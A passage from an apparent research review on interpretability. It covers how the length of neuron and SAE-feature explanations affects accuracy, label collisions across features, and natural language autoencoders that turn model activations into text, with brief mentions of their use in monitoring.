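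Testing with a fixed number of concepts comes closer to isolating the effect of length. For ResNet-50, going from four concepts to five raised the correlation by about 0.02, from 0.355 to 0.377 with SigLIP's probabilities and from 0.296 to 0.314 with human labels. Letting the program choose the number for each neuron gave mixed results. With human labels, it used 4.37 concepts on average and scored 0.292, slightly below the 0.296 for a fixed four.

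An explanation can also be short because the program found little to add. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the ViT neurons have short explanations because many are either very easy or almost impossible to interpret. An easy neuron needs only one concept, and if a neuron is nearly impossible to interpret, no further concept passes the 0.02 threshold.

Longer explanations captured some behaviour that single labels missed. One ResNet-50 neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. CLIP-Dissect and other older methods describe only a neuron's strongest responses, so they miss the response to dog-like animals.

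Even so, the weighted sums are far from complete explanations. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much of the network's behaviour was preserved. Perfect predictions would score 1, and always predicting the neuron's average would score 0. The single labels scored 0.02 and the weighted sums 0.07. They think much of the difficulty is that many neurons have no simple explanation, although a better explainer or judge would also help.

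### Explanations of 23 to 35 words

The test of word limits in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures the same trade-off in ordinary English, on 2,240 features from 28 SAEs. For each question, the judge reads the explanation and three texts on which the feature's activation is low, medium and high. It has to put the texts in order of activation, and only a completely correct order counts, so guessing would succeed one time in six. The full results for the three limits are:

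| Requested words | Limit in tokens | Actual words | Correct orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40 | 23.0 | 57.3% |
| 30 | 80 | 29.3 | 58.9% |
| 60 | 160 | 35.5 | 60.2% |

The explainer didn't keep to the requested lengths, so the test compares explanations of about 23, 29 and 35 words. Accuracy rose by about a quarter of a percentage point per extra word from 23 to 29 words, and by about a fifth of a point per extra word from 29 to 35.

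These gains are small, but a four-word label could still be much less accurate than the explanations tested. For logical formulas, most of the improvement came from the first few concepts. If English explanations behave similarly, accuracy probably rises fastest well below 23 words, where this test has no data.

The test was originally meant to check whether the word limit explained why dominant features, those that account for the largest share of an SAE's activity, had less accurate explanations than the rest. If it did, longer explanations should have helped dominant features more. Longer explanations were slightly more accurate overall, but dominant features stayed 4.5, 4.1 and 4.8 percentage points behind the others at the three limits.

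### Explainers that gain accuracy by being specific

Two recent explainers improve accuracy much more by checking what activates a feature, and their explanations are often longer too. Han and colleagues' agent, SAGE, starts with several possible explanations of the examples that activate a feature most strongly. For each explanation, it writes a test sentence, runs it through the model, and measures the feature's activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another test.

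Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 to write the explanations for both. They tested ten features from each of four layers in each of three language models. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from an explanation, that activate the feature to at least half of its highest known activation. On a simple average over the 12 layers, it was 0.30 with Neuronpedia's method and 0.59 with SAGE. Predictive accuracy, the correlation between predicted and real activations on unseen texts, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

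The difference between the two gains makes sense because SAGE keeps revising an explanation until sentences written from it activate the feature, which is almost exactly what generative accuracy measures. Predicting activity on other texts is a more independent test.

Han and colleagues don't report average lengths, but they print four pairs of explanations. By a simple word count, Neuronpedia's average about 12 words and SAGE's about 19. One feature responds to the ending of "can't". Neuronpedia's explanation was that it responds to negative contractions in general, but "won't" and "don't" didn't activate it at all. SAGE's 16-word explanation corrects this, though "the ending of can't" would be enough to do so and is shorter than either explanation. Most of SAGE's other words describe smaller details, such as the feature's moderate strength and the fact that punctuation doesn't affect it.

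*SAEExplainer* trains a language model to write an explanation directly from a feature's direction. The model proposes six explanations for each feature, and another model writes four texts from each explanation. The first model then learns to imitate the explanation whose texts activate the feature most and to avoid one whose texts activate it clearly less. After two rounds of training, its explanations had much higher generative accuracy than Neuronpedia's default explanations, at 46% compared with 21% on one layer of Gemma-2-9B.

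The paper shows how the explanations of two features changed during training:

| Feature | Stage | Content of the explanation | Words | Generative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | before | naval ships and their specifications | 7 | 0.0 |
| Ships | round 1 | shipbuilding and naval history, ship classes and their fates | 14 | 0.8 |
| Ships | round 2 | building and commissioning of ships, especially for the Royal Navy | 17 | 1.0 |
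| HTML | before | HTML tags and their attributes | 5 | 0.0 |
| HTML | round 1 | HTML tags, specifically one for a table footnote | 10 | 0.0 |
| HTML | round 2 | opening and closing tags for superscript | 14 | 1.0 |

For the HTML feature, doubling the explanation from five words to ten didn't improve accuracy, because the added detail was wrong. Accuracy rose when the explanation identified superscript. "HTML superscript tags" would identify it in three words, fewer than the original explanation, although that wording wasn't tested.

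### When extra words only fit the examples

An added clause can raise a score without improving predictions on new inputs. Mu and Andreas choose their formulas by IoU on a set of images and report the IoU on the same images. A search through tens of thousands of formulas at each step can find an exclusion that happens to fit those images, and a longer maximum length gives the search more chances to do so. The IoU on their curve is probably somewhat too high for long formulas as a result.

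Oikarinen and Weng avoid much of this problem by using separate images to fit the weights, decide whether to add a concept, and calculate the final score. The gain they report from a fifth concept is small, but this separation makes it better evidence that extra length helps on new inputs.

Generative accuracy has a different weakness, because it tests only texts written from the explanation. If an explanation lists several triggers, a test sentence can include all of them, and only one needs to work. For the Dart programming feature, *SAEExplainer*'s explanation has about 30 words and mentions a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts. The test sentence included all of these and produced an activation of 135.5, higher than the feature's previously recorded maximum of 80.6. The combination therefore activates the feature strongly, but the test doesn't show that each item belongs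 in the explanation.

The score also doesn't penalise an explanation for omitting some of the feature's other uses. The paper found signs of this when it varied the number of candidate explanations per feature from two to ten. With more candidates, generative accuracy rose, but the explanations described the feature's effect on the model's output less well. The paper attributes this decline to a preference for explanations that produce high activations, which narrows their meaning.

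A true detail can also have little effect on an explanation's score if it rarely applies. SAGE's explanation of a feature for the word "terrestrial" adds that "aquatic" activates it weakly when the two words appear in the same list. Few test passages are likely to contain such a list, so removing this detail would hardly change the score, even if it is correct.

### How the judge affects the curve

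A longer explanation can improve a score only if the judge interprets the extra words correctly and the test measures what they add. Scores for English explanations and weighted concepts could therefore understate the value of length. The curve for logical formulas must flatten for another reason, because a computer evaluates those formulas exactly.

Oikarinen and Weng repeated their comparison with CLIP, an older and weaker image-text model, as the judge. The explanations of ResNet-50's neurons stayed the same, but their scores changed:

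| Explanation | SigLIP as judge | CLIP as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One label (CLIP-Dissect) | 0.187 | 0.173 |
| Weighted concepts from human labels | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Weighted concepts from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.296 |

With the weaker judge, the advantage of the SigLIP explanations over single labels fell by about a third, from 0.190 to 0.124. This is probably partly because the weaker judge, unlike the original one, isn't from the same model family as the explainer. The explanations from human labels don't have that connection, yet their advantage still fell by 22%, so a weaker judge does seem to reduce the gain from longer explanations. These judges assess each concept separately, so the test doesn't show how well a language model handles a long sentence with several conditions.

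The score also depends on the judge's vocabulary. Some of the human labels are rare words such as "leporid", a category that includes rabbits. Oikarinen and Weng say that a judge may find such concepts hard to understand from the name alone. Adding a short definition could raise the score without making the concept broader or narrower.

The type of question used to test an explanation also determines which words can improve its score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* used 80 artificial features, each with one strong trigger and one weaker one, and compared a correct explanation of each feature with one of similar length that reversed the two triggers. The correct explanation scored higher for all 80 features on the ordering test, for 67 when the task was to predict activations on a coarse scale, and for at most 22 with the yes-or-no methods. Accurate words about the strength of a response therefore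 add almost nothing to the score in yes-or-no tests. Short semantic regexes and longer English explanations get comparable detection scores, but the longer explanations may still contain accurate details about strength that detection scores cannot reflect.

A stronger judge doesn't always reveal larger differences, however. On six SAEs, the paper compared two explainers and two judges, using the small model Mistral-7B and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles. It measured how far dominant features fell behind the others, in percentage points:

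| Explainer | Mistral-7B as judge | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.3 | 18.8 |

For both explainers, the gap was much larger when the same model also acted as judge, possibly because a model can interpret its own wording more easily. Oikarinen and Weng recommend separate models for the two roles because an explainer might get a concept wrong, or describe it in a way that people can't follow, and still score well with a judge that makes the same mistake. Longer explanations leave more room for this kind of wording, so a gain measured with one judge needs checking with another.

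## When one short label fits many features

A label can predict one feature's activity well and fit a hundred other features equally well. The usual accuracy scores would not show this, because each compares one explanation with one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls this problem descriptive collision, where several features have the same explanation. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one feature has several meanings.

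### 722 features and 235 labels

McCann looked for different features that had the same human-written label. The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which traced how language models carry out particular tasks, such as matching a verb to its subject, through small networks of SAE features. An expert labelled each feature after examining the texts that activate it. The 722 features, from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, have only 235 different labels between them, with an average length of 2.98 words. Of these features, 593 (82.1%) share their label with at least one other.

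On average, a label covers 3.07 features, but this figure makes collisions look milder than they are. More than half of the labels (129 of 235) belong to a single feature, while a few labels cover very many. For a feature picked at random, the average number of features with its label is at least 20. These are some of the most common labels:

| Label | Features | Sites | Features per site |
|---|---|---|---|
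| plural nouns | 101 | 18 | 5.6 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 | 2.4 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |
| promotes plural verbs | 18 | 6 | 3.0 |
| predicts plural verbs | 14 | 7 | 2.0 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 | 10.0 |
| promotes plural verb forms | 9 | 1 | 9.0 |

A site is one component in one layer, such as the attention output of layer 3.

McCann treats labels as the same only if their wording is identical, so the three labels about plural verbs count as different even though they mean much the same thing. Together they cover 41 features. A count based on meaning would therefore find more collisions.

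The annotators could also add notes, and some of these distinguish features with the same label. The notes on various "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing, multiple languages, or predicting "are" and "were". Only 70 features have a note, and 39 of those notes contain a qualification, such as "mostly" or "except", that the label leaves out.

### How many bits a label conveys

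McCann measures the problem in bits. Picking out one of N equally likely features takes log₂ N bits. If n features share a label, someone who has read the label still needs log₂ n bits to tell which of them it refers to. A randomly chosen feature has that label with probability n/N, so the average number of bits still missing is the sum of (n/N) log₂ n over all labels. The labels convey the rest:

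I(F;A) = log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n

Here F is the feature, A is its label, and I(F;A) is their mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other.

Suppose that there are eight features. Four have the label "plural nouns", two have "singular nouns", one has "verbs" and one has "commas". Identifying a feature takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. After reading the label, someone is still missing

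(4/8) × 2 + (2/8) × 1 + (1/8) × 0 + (1/8) × 0 = 1.25 bits

so the labels convey 1.75 bits. If each of the four labels covered two features, they would convey 2 bits, the most that four labels can.

Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits. The labels convey 6.65 of these, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. If the annotators had used their 235 labels equally often, the labels would have conveyed log₂ 235 = 7.88 bits. Having too few labels accounts for 1.62 of the missing bits, and using some labels much more than others accounts for the remaining 1.23.

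We should expect some labels to fit several features if features and concepts don't match one to one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of data points. They show that matching concepts to neurons can produce different pairs from matching neurons to concepts, because one concept can match many neurons and one neuron can match many concepts.

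### Why detection scores can miss collisions

McCann proves that two features with the same label must get the same detection score if they fire on the same test passages. The proof is two lines long because the calculation uses no information about any other feature. If "plural nouns" scores 0.95 for one feature, it might score 0.95 for the other 100 too.

The proof requires the two features to fire on exactly the same test passages, and many features that share a label probably don't. If a feature fires on plural nouns only in algebra, the label "plural nouns" is too broad. A detection test can catch this if the inactive passages include plural nouns from other subjects, and random passages often will because plural nouns are so common. An ordinary detection test therefore has a good chance of working on McCann's main example.

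Rarer triggers are harder to test because a small random sample seldom contains them. "2001" in the example from Huang and colleagues is one such trigger. EleutherAI's early detection test used only 20 random inactive passages per feature. For the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the overly broad label "stop" could get a perfect score if none of those 20 passages contained "stop".

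Detection can also give the same score to quite different labels for one feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) ran an explainer repeatedly on a feature of Pythia-160M, using a new sample of texts each time. A label about sections of academic papers and another about technical questions on forums both got a detection score of 0.60, though their simulation scores were −0.32 and 0.71. But simulation doesn't reliably solve this problem, because its scores also varied when the labels hardly did. For another feature, five nearly identical labels about algebraic equations got simulation scores between −0.18 and 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

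### Close negative examples

One remedy is to use close negatives as the inactive passages. These are similar to the active passages but don't activate the feature. For the "stop" feature, "we stop at the next station" would be a close negative. If all the inactive passages were like this, a judge using the label "stop" would accept every one, and the label's balanced accuracy would fall from 1 to 0.5. A judge using the correct label would reject them. Ma and colleagues search for close negatives and report that they expose biases in existing interpretability methods.

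In 2024, EleutherAI tried to find such passages by looking for features whose decoder directions were similar to that of the feature under test. It used the passages that activate those features as counterexamples. But similar features often fire together, so these passages may also activate the feature under test. EleutherAI's approach didn't fully account for this.

### Scores that compare features

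McCann's discrimination score avoids this problem by using only passages on which exactly one of the two features fires. For a feature f with explanation E, the procedure is:

1. Find the k features that overlap most with f, measured by the IoU of the texts on which they fire.
2. For each of these neighbours, draw m pairs of texts. Only f fires on the first text in each pair, and only the neighbour fires on the second.
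3. Give the judge E and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
4. Calculate the share of pairs in which the judge rates the first text higher.

If f fires on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour fires on plural nouns in biology, both texts in a pair fit the label "plural nouns", so the judge has to guess and the score is about 0.5. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", the score should be close to 1.

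The score works only alongside an ordinary accuracy test. The label "algebra" would also separate these two features perfectly, although most words in an algebra textbook aren't plural nouns. If two features always fire on the same texts, there are no pairs to draw in step 2, and no description of when the features fire could distinguish them.

With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that discrimination scoring needs about 32 times as much judging as detection scoring. The real difference may be much smaller, because the 32 pairs contain 64 texts and EleutherAI's detection test already has the judge read 70 passages per feature. Finding the neighbours takes no judge calls, but it can mean comparing every pair of features, which is about 134 million pairs for an SAE with 16,384 features. McCann has not yet tested the method with a judge, so it is unclear how well current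 explanations would do.

McCann's alternative, collision-adjusted detection, divides a label's detection score by the number of features that have the label. It needs no new judge calls, so researchers can apply it to existing data. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.95/101, or about 0.009.

This penalty is too crude to rank explanations. A label that scores 0.95 and belongs to two features would get 0.475, less than the 0.5 a useless label gets when it belongs to only one. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" for one feature and "plural nouns" for the next. The adjusted score would then reward variety in wording and favor longer explanations, which are less likely to match exactly.

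The choice of neighbours matters as much as the scoring rule. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an earlier test called the sort eval, in which a judge sees texts that activate each of two features and decides which feature a new text is more likely to activate. This test is easy when the two features are picked at random. A commenter on the post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* considered a judge that knows only which broad category each feature belongs to. With 25 categories of equal size, two random features share a category 4% of the time, and the judge guesses wrong in half of those cases, for an error rate of 2%. With five categories, the error rate would be only 10%.

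In McCann's data, 82.1% of the features share a label with another feature, but two features chosen at random share one only about 3% of the time. A judge that could tell apart any two features with different labels would therefore be wrong in only about 1.5% of random comparisons. For the same reason, Chen's check, which replaces an explanation with one from another feature, can show that the judge uses the explanation but would rarely reveal that two features share a label.

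The sort eval complements discrimination scoring by giving the judge example texts instead of labels. If the judge can tell two neighbouring features apart using their examples but not their labels, better labels should help. If it fails with both, the features may have no difference that a label could describe.

### Whether shortness causes collisions

McCann attributes collisions partly to length, arguing that there are far fewer possible short labels than features. This isn't true of three-word labels. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000³ three-word combinations, or a trillion. Most are nonsense, but even if only one in a thousand made sense, there would be a billion labels, about 29 for every feature in the 34-million-feature SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. The 722 features in the study could each have had a different one-word label.

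Far fewer labels are *true* of a given feature, but several of the same length often are, and the choice between them determines whether two features get the same label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes two features of Pythia-160M with similar decoder directions. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". On the test texts, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. "Determiners" would be a true label for both features, while the two-word labels "definite articles" and "possessive determiners" would distinguish them.

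A shorter label can also be more specific. *SAEVerbalizer*'s "forever" is narrower than the four-word label it replaced. Extra words don't always reduce ambiguity, since "promotes plural verb forms" is one word longer than "promotes plural verbs" but hardly narrows the meaning.

A more likely cause is that explainers usually see one feature at a time. An explainer shown only texts in which a feature fires on definite articles has no basis for choosing "definite articles" over "determiners" unless it is also shown that a neighbouring feature fires on other determiners. Instructions also affect the choice. In a separate study by Marks and colleagues, people who described features often named a subject, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns". The researchers suggest testing different instructions. *SAEVerbalizer* discourages vague labels by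 telling the model that filters its explanations to be conservative about words such as "things", "terms" and "important words".

Length still matters when the difference between two features takes several words to describe. Adding the annotators' notes on algebra and scientific writing would make some labels unique, but "plural nouns in algebra" is twice as long as "plural nouns". A strict two-word limit would probably leave some features sharing a label, even with a well-informed explainer.

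McCann's data cannot show how many, because nobody varied label length while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would have an explainer label the same features at several lengths, with and without examples from neighbouring features. If adding those examples removed most collisions among three-word labels, the main problem would be the usual way of choosing labels, but if only the longer labels became distinct, it would be the limit on length.

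### Two models, many layers and a selected sample

The 722 features come from two models, and a label that applies to one feature in each model isn't obviously a fault. But combining the models accounts for little of the result. McCann reports that the labels convey 61.8% of the maximum number of bits for Gemma and 80.9% for Pythia. With the paper's counts of 470 and 277 features, about 3.4 bits are missing for Gemma and 1.5 for Pythia. The weighted average is 2.7, close to the 2.85 for both models together. (The two counts add up to 747, and the one duplicate that the paper mentions doesn't explain the difference from 722.)

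The objection about layers is stronger. Of the 106 labels with more than one feature, 60 appear in at least two layers. McCann treats these as collisions between distinct parts of the model, because each SAE feature belongs to one layer. But layers pass information forward, and Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs trained on nearby layers are highly similar. If the model represents plural nouns across ten layers, ten SAEs may each learn a feature for them, and the same label would be correct for all ten. McCann acknowledges that some collisions may be harmless for this reason.

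McCann's figures put a limit on how much layers can explain. The 15 most common labels account for 2.22 of the 2.85 missing bits. Knowing each feature's site as well could supply up to 2 of the 2.85 bits, but at least 0.84 would still be missing, even if the features with each label were spread evenly over McCann's sites. All ten features labelled "she" are at one site, as are all nine labelled "he", so the site can't distinguish the features within either group.

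The way Marks and colleagues selected the features is a bigger obstacle to generalising from these numbers. To study subject-verb agreement, they compared inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and kept the features that most affected whether the model preferred "is" or "are". This method selects for features that respond to singular and plural. Their other main task was to predict people's professions from biographies in which gender was a misleading clue. The 15 most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, so a random sample of features would probably have fewer collisions.

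McCann expects automated explainers to give different features the same label at least as often as the experts did, because the explainers work from fewer examples, but hasn't measured this. To measure it, researchers would need to compare the meanings of explanations or run the discrimination test. Counting exact matches would work poorly because the wording of English explanations often changes from run to run even for one feature, so two features with the same meaning would rarely get identical sentences.

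### Whether a label has to be unique

Every SAE feature already has a number that identifies it, so a label is useful mainly for what it tells a reader about the feature. Some tasks require only a broad category. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, which let it rely on gender instead of profession. They inspected the 67 features that mattered most to the classifier, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. On biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. They only had to decide whether each feature was relevant, so it made no difference whether the label "she" could fit several of them.

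Shared descriptions can be an advantage. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* has a language model read feature descriptions and group similar features, which makes a diagram of a model's computation easier to follow. On a two-step task of finding a capital city, the method identified a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. Unique descriptions for every feature could make such groups harder to see.

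A shared label causes trouble when it hides a difference that affects the reader's decision. Anthropic gives the example of a "flower" feature that fires on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Anyone who used the label to predict when the feature fires, or to decide which feature to switch off, could be wrong. The claim that a model uses "a plural nouns feature" for some task could refer to any of 101 features in McCann's data.

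The right label for the two determiner features can depend on the question. Researchers artificially activated each feature in 18 prompts where neither was naturally active. Both tended to make the model more likely to produce the same word, "aim", and their overall effects on its predictions were very similar. One label for both may be enough for someone studying how the features affect the output, but someone who wants to know when each feature fires needs to know that one responds to "the" and the other to possessives.

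## Compressing activations into text under a length limit

The methods described so far write an explanation and then measure its accuracy and length. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead learns to write explanations that fit as much information as possible into a limited amount of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

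An NLA explains a layer's whole activation vector at one token. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, that vector has 3,584 numbers. An SAE would split it into active features, each with its own label, while an NLA describes all of it in one text, so we can't use NLA results to determine how long a feature's label should be. The results are still useful for seeing how a model writes when training rewards fidelity within a fixed amount of text.

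### From vector to text and back

An NLA has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the language model under study. Training repeats these steps:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector of the same size.
3. A program measures the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one.
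4. The reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce that distance, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the kinds of text that led to small distances.

The reconstructor does a similar job to the judge in earlier methods, but it has to predict thousands of numbers instead of one. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

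where h is the original vector, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average of all the vectors. Perfect rebuilding gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would produce.

This score does not measure whether the text is readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from unprepared copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense. They therefore added a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 summarised passages of text up to a given token. They then trained both parts of the NLA on pairs of summaries and vectors. FVE was typically 0.3–0.4 after the warm start, and joint training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

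During joint training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to ordinary English. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had just after the warm start (Šekrst and Geld, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

The other constraint is length. The verbalizers for Claude models write fewer than 500 tokens. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) reports that the ones Anthropic released for open models write 130 on average and 150 at most. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 130-token text can carry at most about 2,030 bits, and readable English carries far fewer because many of its words are predictable. The penalty therefore makes the text easier to follow but reduces how much information it can carry.

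### What the limit removes

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B tested what happens to words that carry no information. Researchers added the same sentence, a Roman senator's call to destroy Carthage, to every summary in the warm start, and the verbalizer learned to end all its explanations with it. Joint training then removed the sentence from every explanation in fewer than 100 iterations, about 12% of the full run.

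The researchers attribute this to the limit of 150 tokens. A sentence identical for every vector gives the reconstructor no information about any of them, so the verbalizer can lower the error by using those tokens for words that vary with the vector. The penalty on unusual writing would, if anything, have favoured keeping the sentence, because the warm start had made it normal. When Claude instead spread praise of Carthage throughout the summaries, the references were harder to cut, but only 9% of explanations still mentioned the city after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. A run with a looser limit would show how much the limit contributes to these removals.

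So a limit can remove padding without any explicit reward for brevity. However, it still leaves considerable room for unnecessary length, because shortening an explanation that is already within the limit doesn't increase the reward. Another experiment, on Qwen3-8B, subtracted a small penalty from the reward for every token. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, explanations used 28% fewer tokens and FVE rose slightly, by 0.007. With 0.002, they were about 40% shorter and FVE fell by 0.015. The reconstructor accidentally stayed fixed during joint training in these runs, but repeating two of the penalties with correct training gave similar results.

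More than a quarter of the text was therefore unnecessary for rebuilding the vector. The experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction came from terser wording and how much from leaving content out. Readers would probably welcome terser wording, but the effect of leaving content out depends on what they wanted to know.

At the largest penalty, 0.03 per token, most of the verbalizer's explanations were a few words repeating the end of the input, or just the final token, and a few were empty. The final token is very useful for rebuilding the vector but useless to someone who already has the input.

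Shortening explanations after training lowers FVE more than training the verbalizer under a length penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model compress finished explanations to two or three sentences, and FVE fell substantially. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so the loss came from missing content and not from unfamiliar wording. This is compatible with the Qwen3-8B result, where explanations became shorter with little loss of FVE. A model that summarises a finished text has no information about which details the reconstructor relies on, whereas a verbalizer trained under a length penalty can learn to keep them.

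### Which words carry the information

Explanations for the open model Gemma 3 12B almost always have three parts. The first describes the kind of document and its subject, the second quotes and interprets some of the surrounding text, and the third describes the current token and what might follow it. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that removing the third part increased the reconstruction error far more than removing the first two together.

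In a related test on Qwen2.5-7B, every warm-start summary was cut to its last paragraph. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for one trained on full summaries. This suggests that a description of the final token contains most of the information needed for reconstruction.

This pattern may not be general. *NLA thought anchors*, which also examines Qwen2.5-7B, finds that the first sentence matters most, both for reconstruction and for whether the explanation contains the model's eventual answer. Its vectors come from just before the model answers a question, where the text around the final token may be less informative. The instructions for the warm-start summaries also determine the order of the paragraphs, so different instructions could change where the important words appear.

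*NLA v3*, an online demonstration, uses a verbalizer trained on texts that stop at a random point between 1 and 120 tokens. Because the reconstructor may receive only the beginning, the verbalizer learns to put what matters most for reconstruction first. The demonstration displays the FVE for the first line, the first two lines and so on, so readers can choose their own balance of length and fidelity. However, the information is still ordered by its usefulness for reconstruction.

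For someone studying a long conversation, the number of explanations matters more than the length of each. At 130 tokens per explanation, explaining every token of a 1,000-token conversation would produce about 130,000 tokens of text. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations to find out which positions are worth explaining. They looked for explanations that mentioned a particular threat, such as a hidden instruction in a document. On three of their four datasets, explaining only the best 5% of positions preserved 95.8% of the success rate from explaining every position. For the 1,000-token conversation, that would reduce the reading to about 6,500 tokens.

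They chose those positions from the structure of the conversation, for example whether a token belongs to the user's message or to the markers before the reply. This worked better than using the best single signal from inside the model in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies the same choice of positions for comparing an original model with a fine-tuned version.

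### Identifying a vector without explaining it

A text can contain enough information to identify a vector and still describe it wrongly. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation that describes a state inside a model as one that "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and in which the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can find the right vector from the list of words alone, deleting the claim about bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words changed the rebuilt vector. To test the original claim, researchers would have to alter the state and see whether the model stops softening bad news.

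Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed a similar method and ran into this problem in practice. The explanations had up to 128 tokens, and the rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 means the directions are identical. For each of 1,000 vectors, Chalnev generated an explanation, turned it back into a vector and found the nearest original, which was the correct one 95.7% of the time.

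Chalnev concluded that this result mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Picking one of 1,000 equally likely vectors takes only about 10 bits, and a text can supply that much information while getting many things wrong. In one example, the input was about Alice giving apples to Bob, and the explanation described Sarah giving away marbles. It got the general situation right but the giver's name and the object wrong. Shared feature labels have the opposite problem, because they can be true of a feature without identifying it.

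Chalnev's explanations also missed information that the vectors contained. For an arithmetic problem such as "4 * 7 =", they mostly mentioned numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer was. On problems of medium difficulty, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors, always identified the first digit of the answer.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying a vector and describing it correctly. The test used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and compared pairs of texts to see which one the reconstructor turned into a vector closer to the original. The right explanation produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with an explanation of a different conversation. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the unaltered explanation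 produced the closer vector only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 35 conversations the difference could be due to chance.

The angles between the vectors show why. The rebuilt vector is normally about 22 degrees from the original, and changes to the text increase that error as follows:

| Change to the explanation | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false, almost all words kept | 0.06 degrees |
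| Light paraphrase, all claims kept | 1.78 degrees |
| Explanation of another conversation | 23.86 degrees |

The reconstructor was far more sensitive to harmless rewording than to a false claim, so a reward based on its error will do little to correct a single wrong word in a long text.

The test has a weakness that probably makes the NLA look worse than it is. Denamganaï treats the verbalizer's original explanation as true, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations make false claims at a substantial rate. If the conversation was about neither trademarks nor copyright, there is no reason to expect the original to win, and such pairs would pull the result towards 50%. The vector might also lack the detail, since it comes from a single position near the end of the conversation.

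Even so, other evidence shows that good reconstruction doesn't depend on true claims. Denamganaï reviews an experiment in which researchers started an NLA from deliberately false summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal NLA, although a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The normal NLA's share was 7.6%, down from 21% before joint training. The pressure that quickly eliminated the sentence about Carthage did not eliminate false statements, because a false statement that varies with the vector can still help identify it.

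### Whether better reconstruction makes explanations more useful

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that explanations become more informative during training. They built five tests around information that a vector should contain, and trained NLAs for three Claude models. Scores improved as FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. For instance, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. This NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor guide to which of several NLAs is most useful.

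The researchers also tested some explanations by intervention, as Šekrst and Geld recommend. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the NLA's explanation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the explanation to mouse-related ones, such as "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt vectors from both versions. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activations changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that this evidence comes from the model's behaviour after the change, not the reconstruction score. That is a fair objection to the score, but the experiment also shows that NLA explanations can be specific enough to test.

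Explanations can also contain more than a summary of the input. Torrielli and colleagues applied the released NLAs to models separately trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The explanations named the model's own secret word at 12–25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The input text was identical, so the difference must come from the models.

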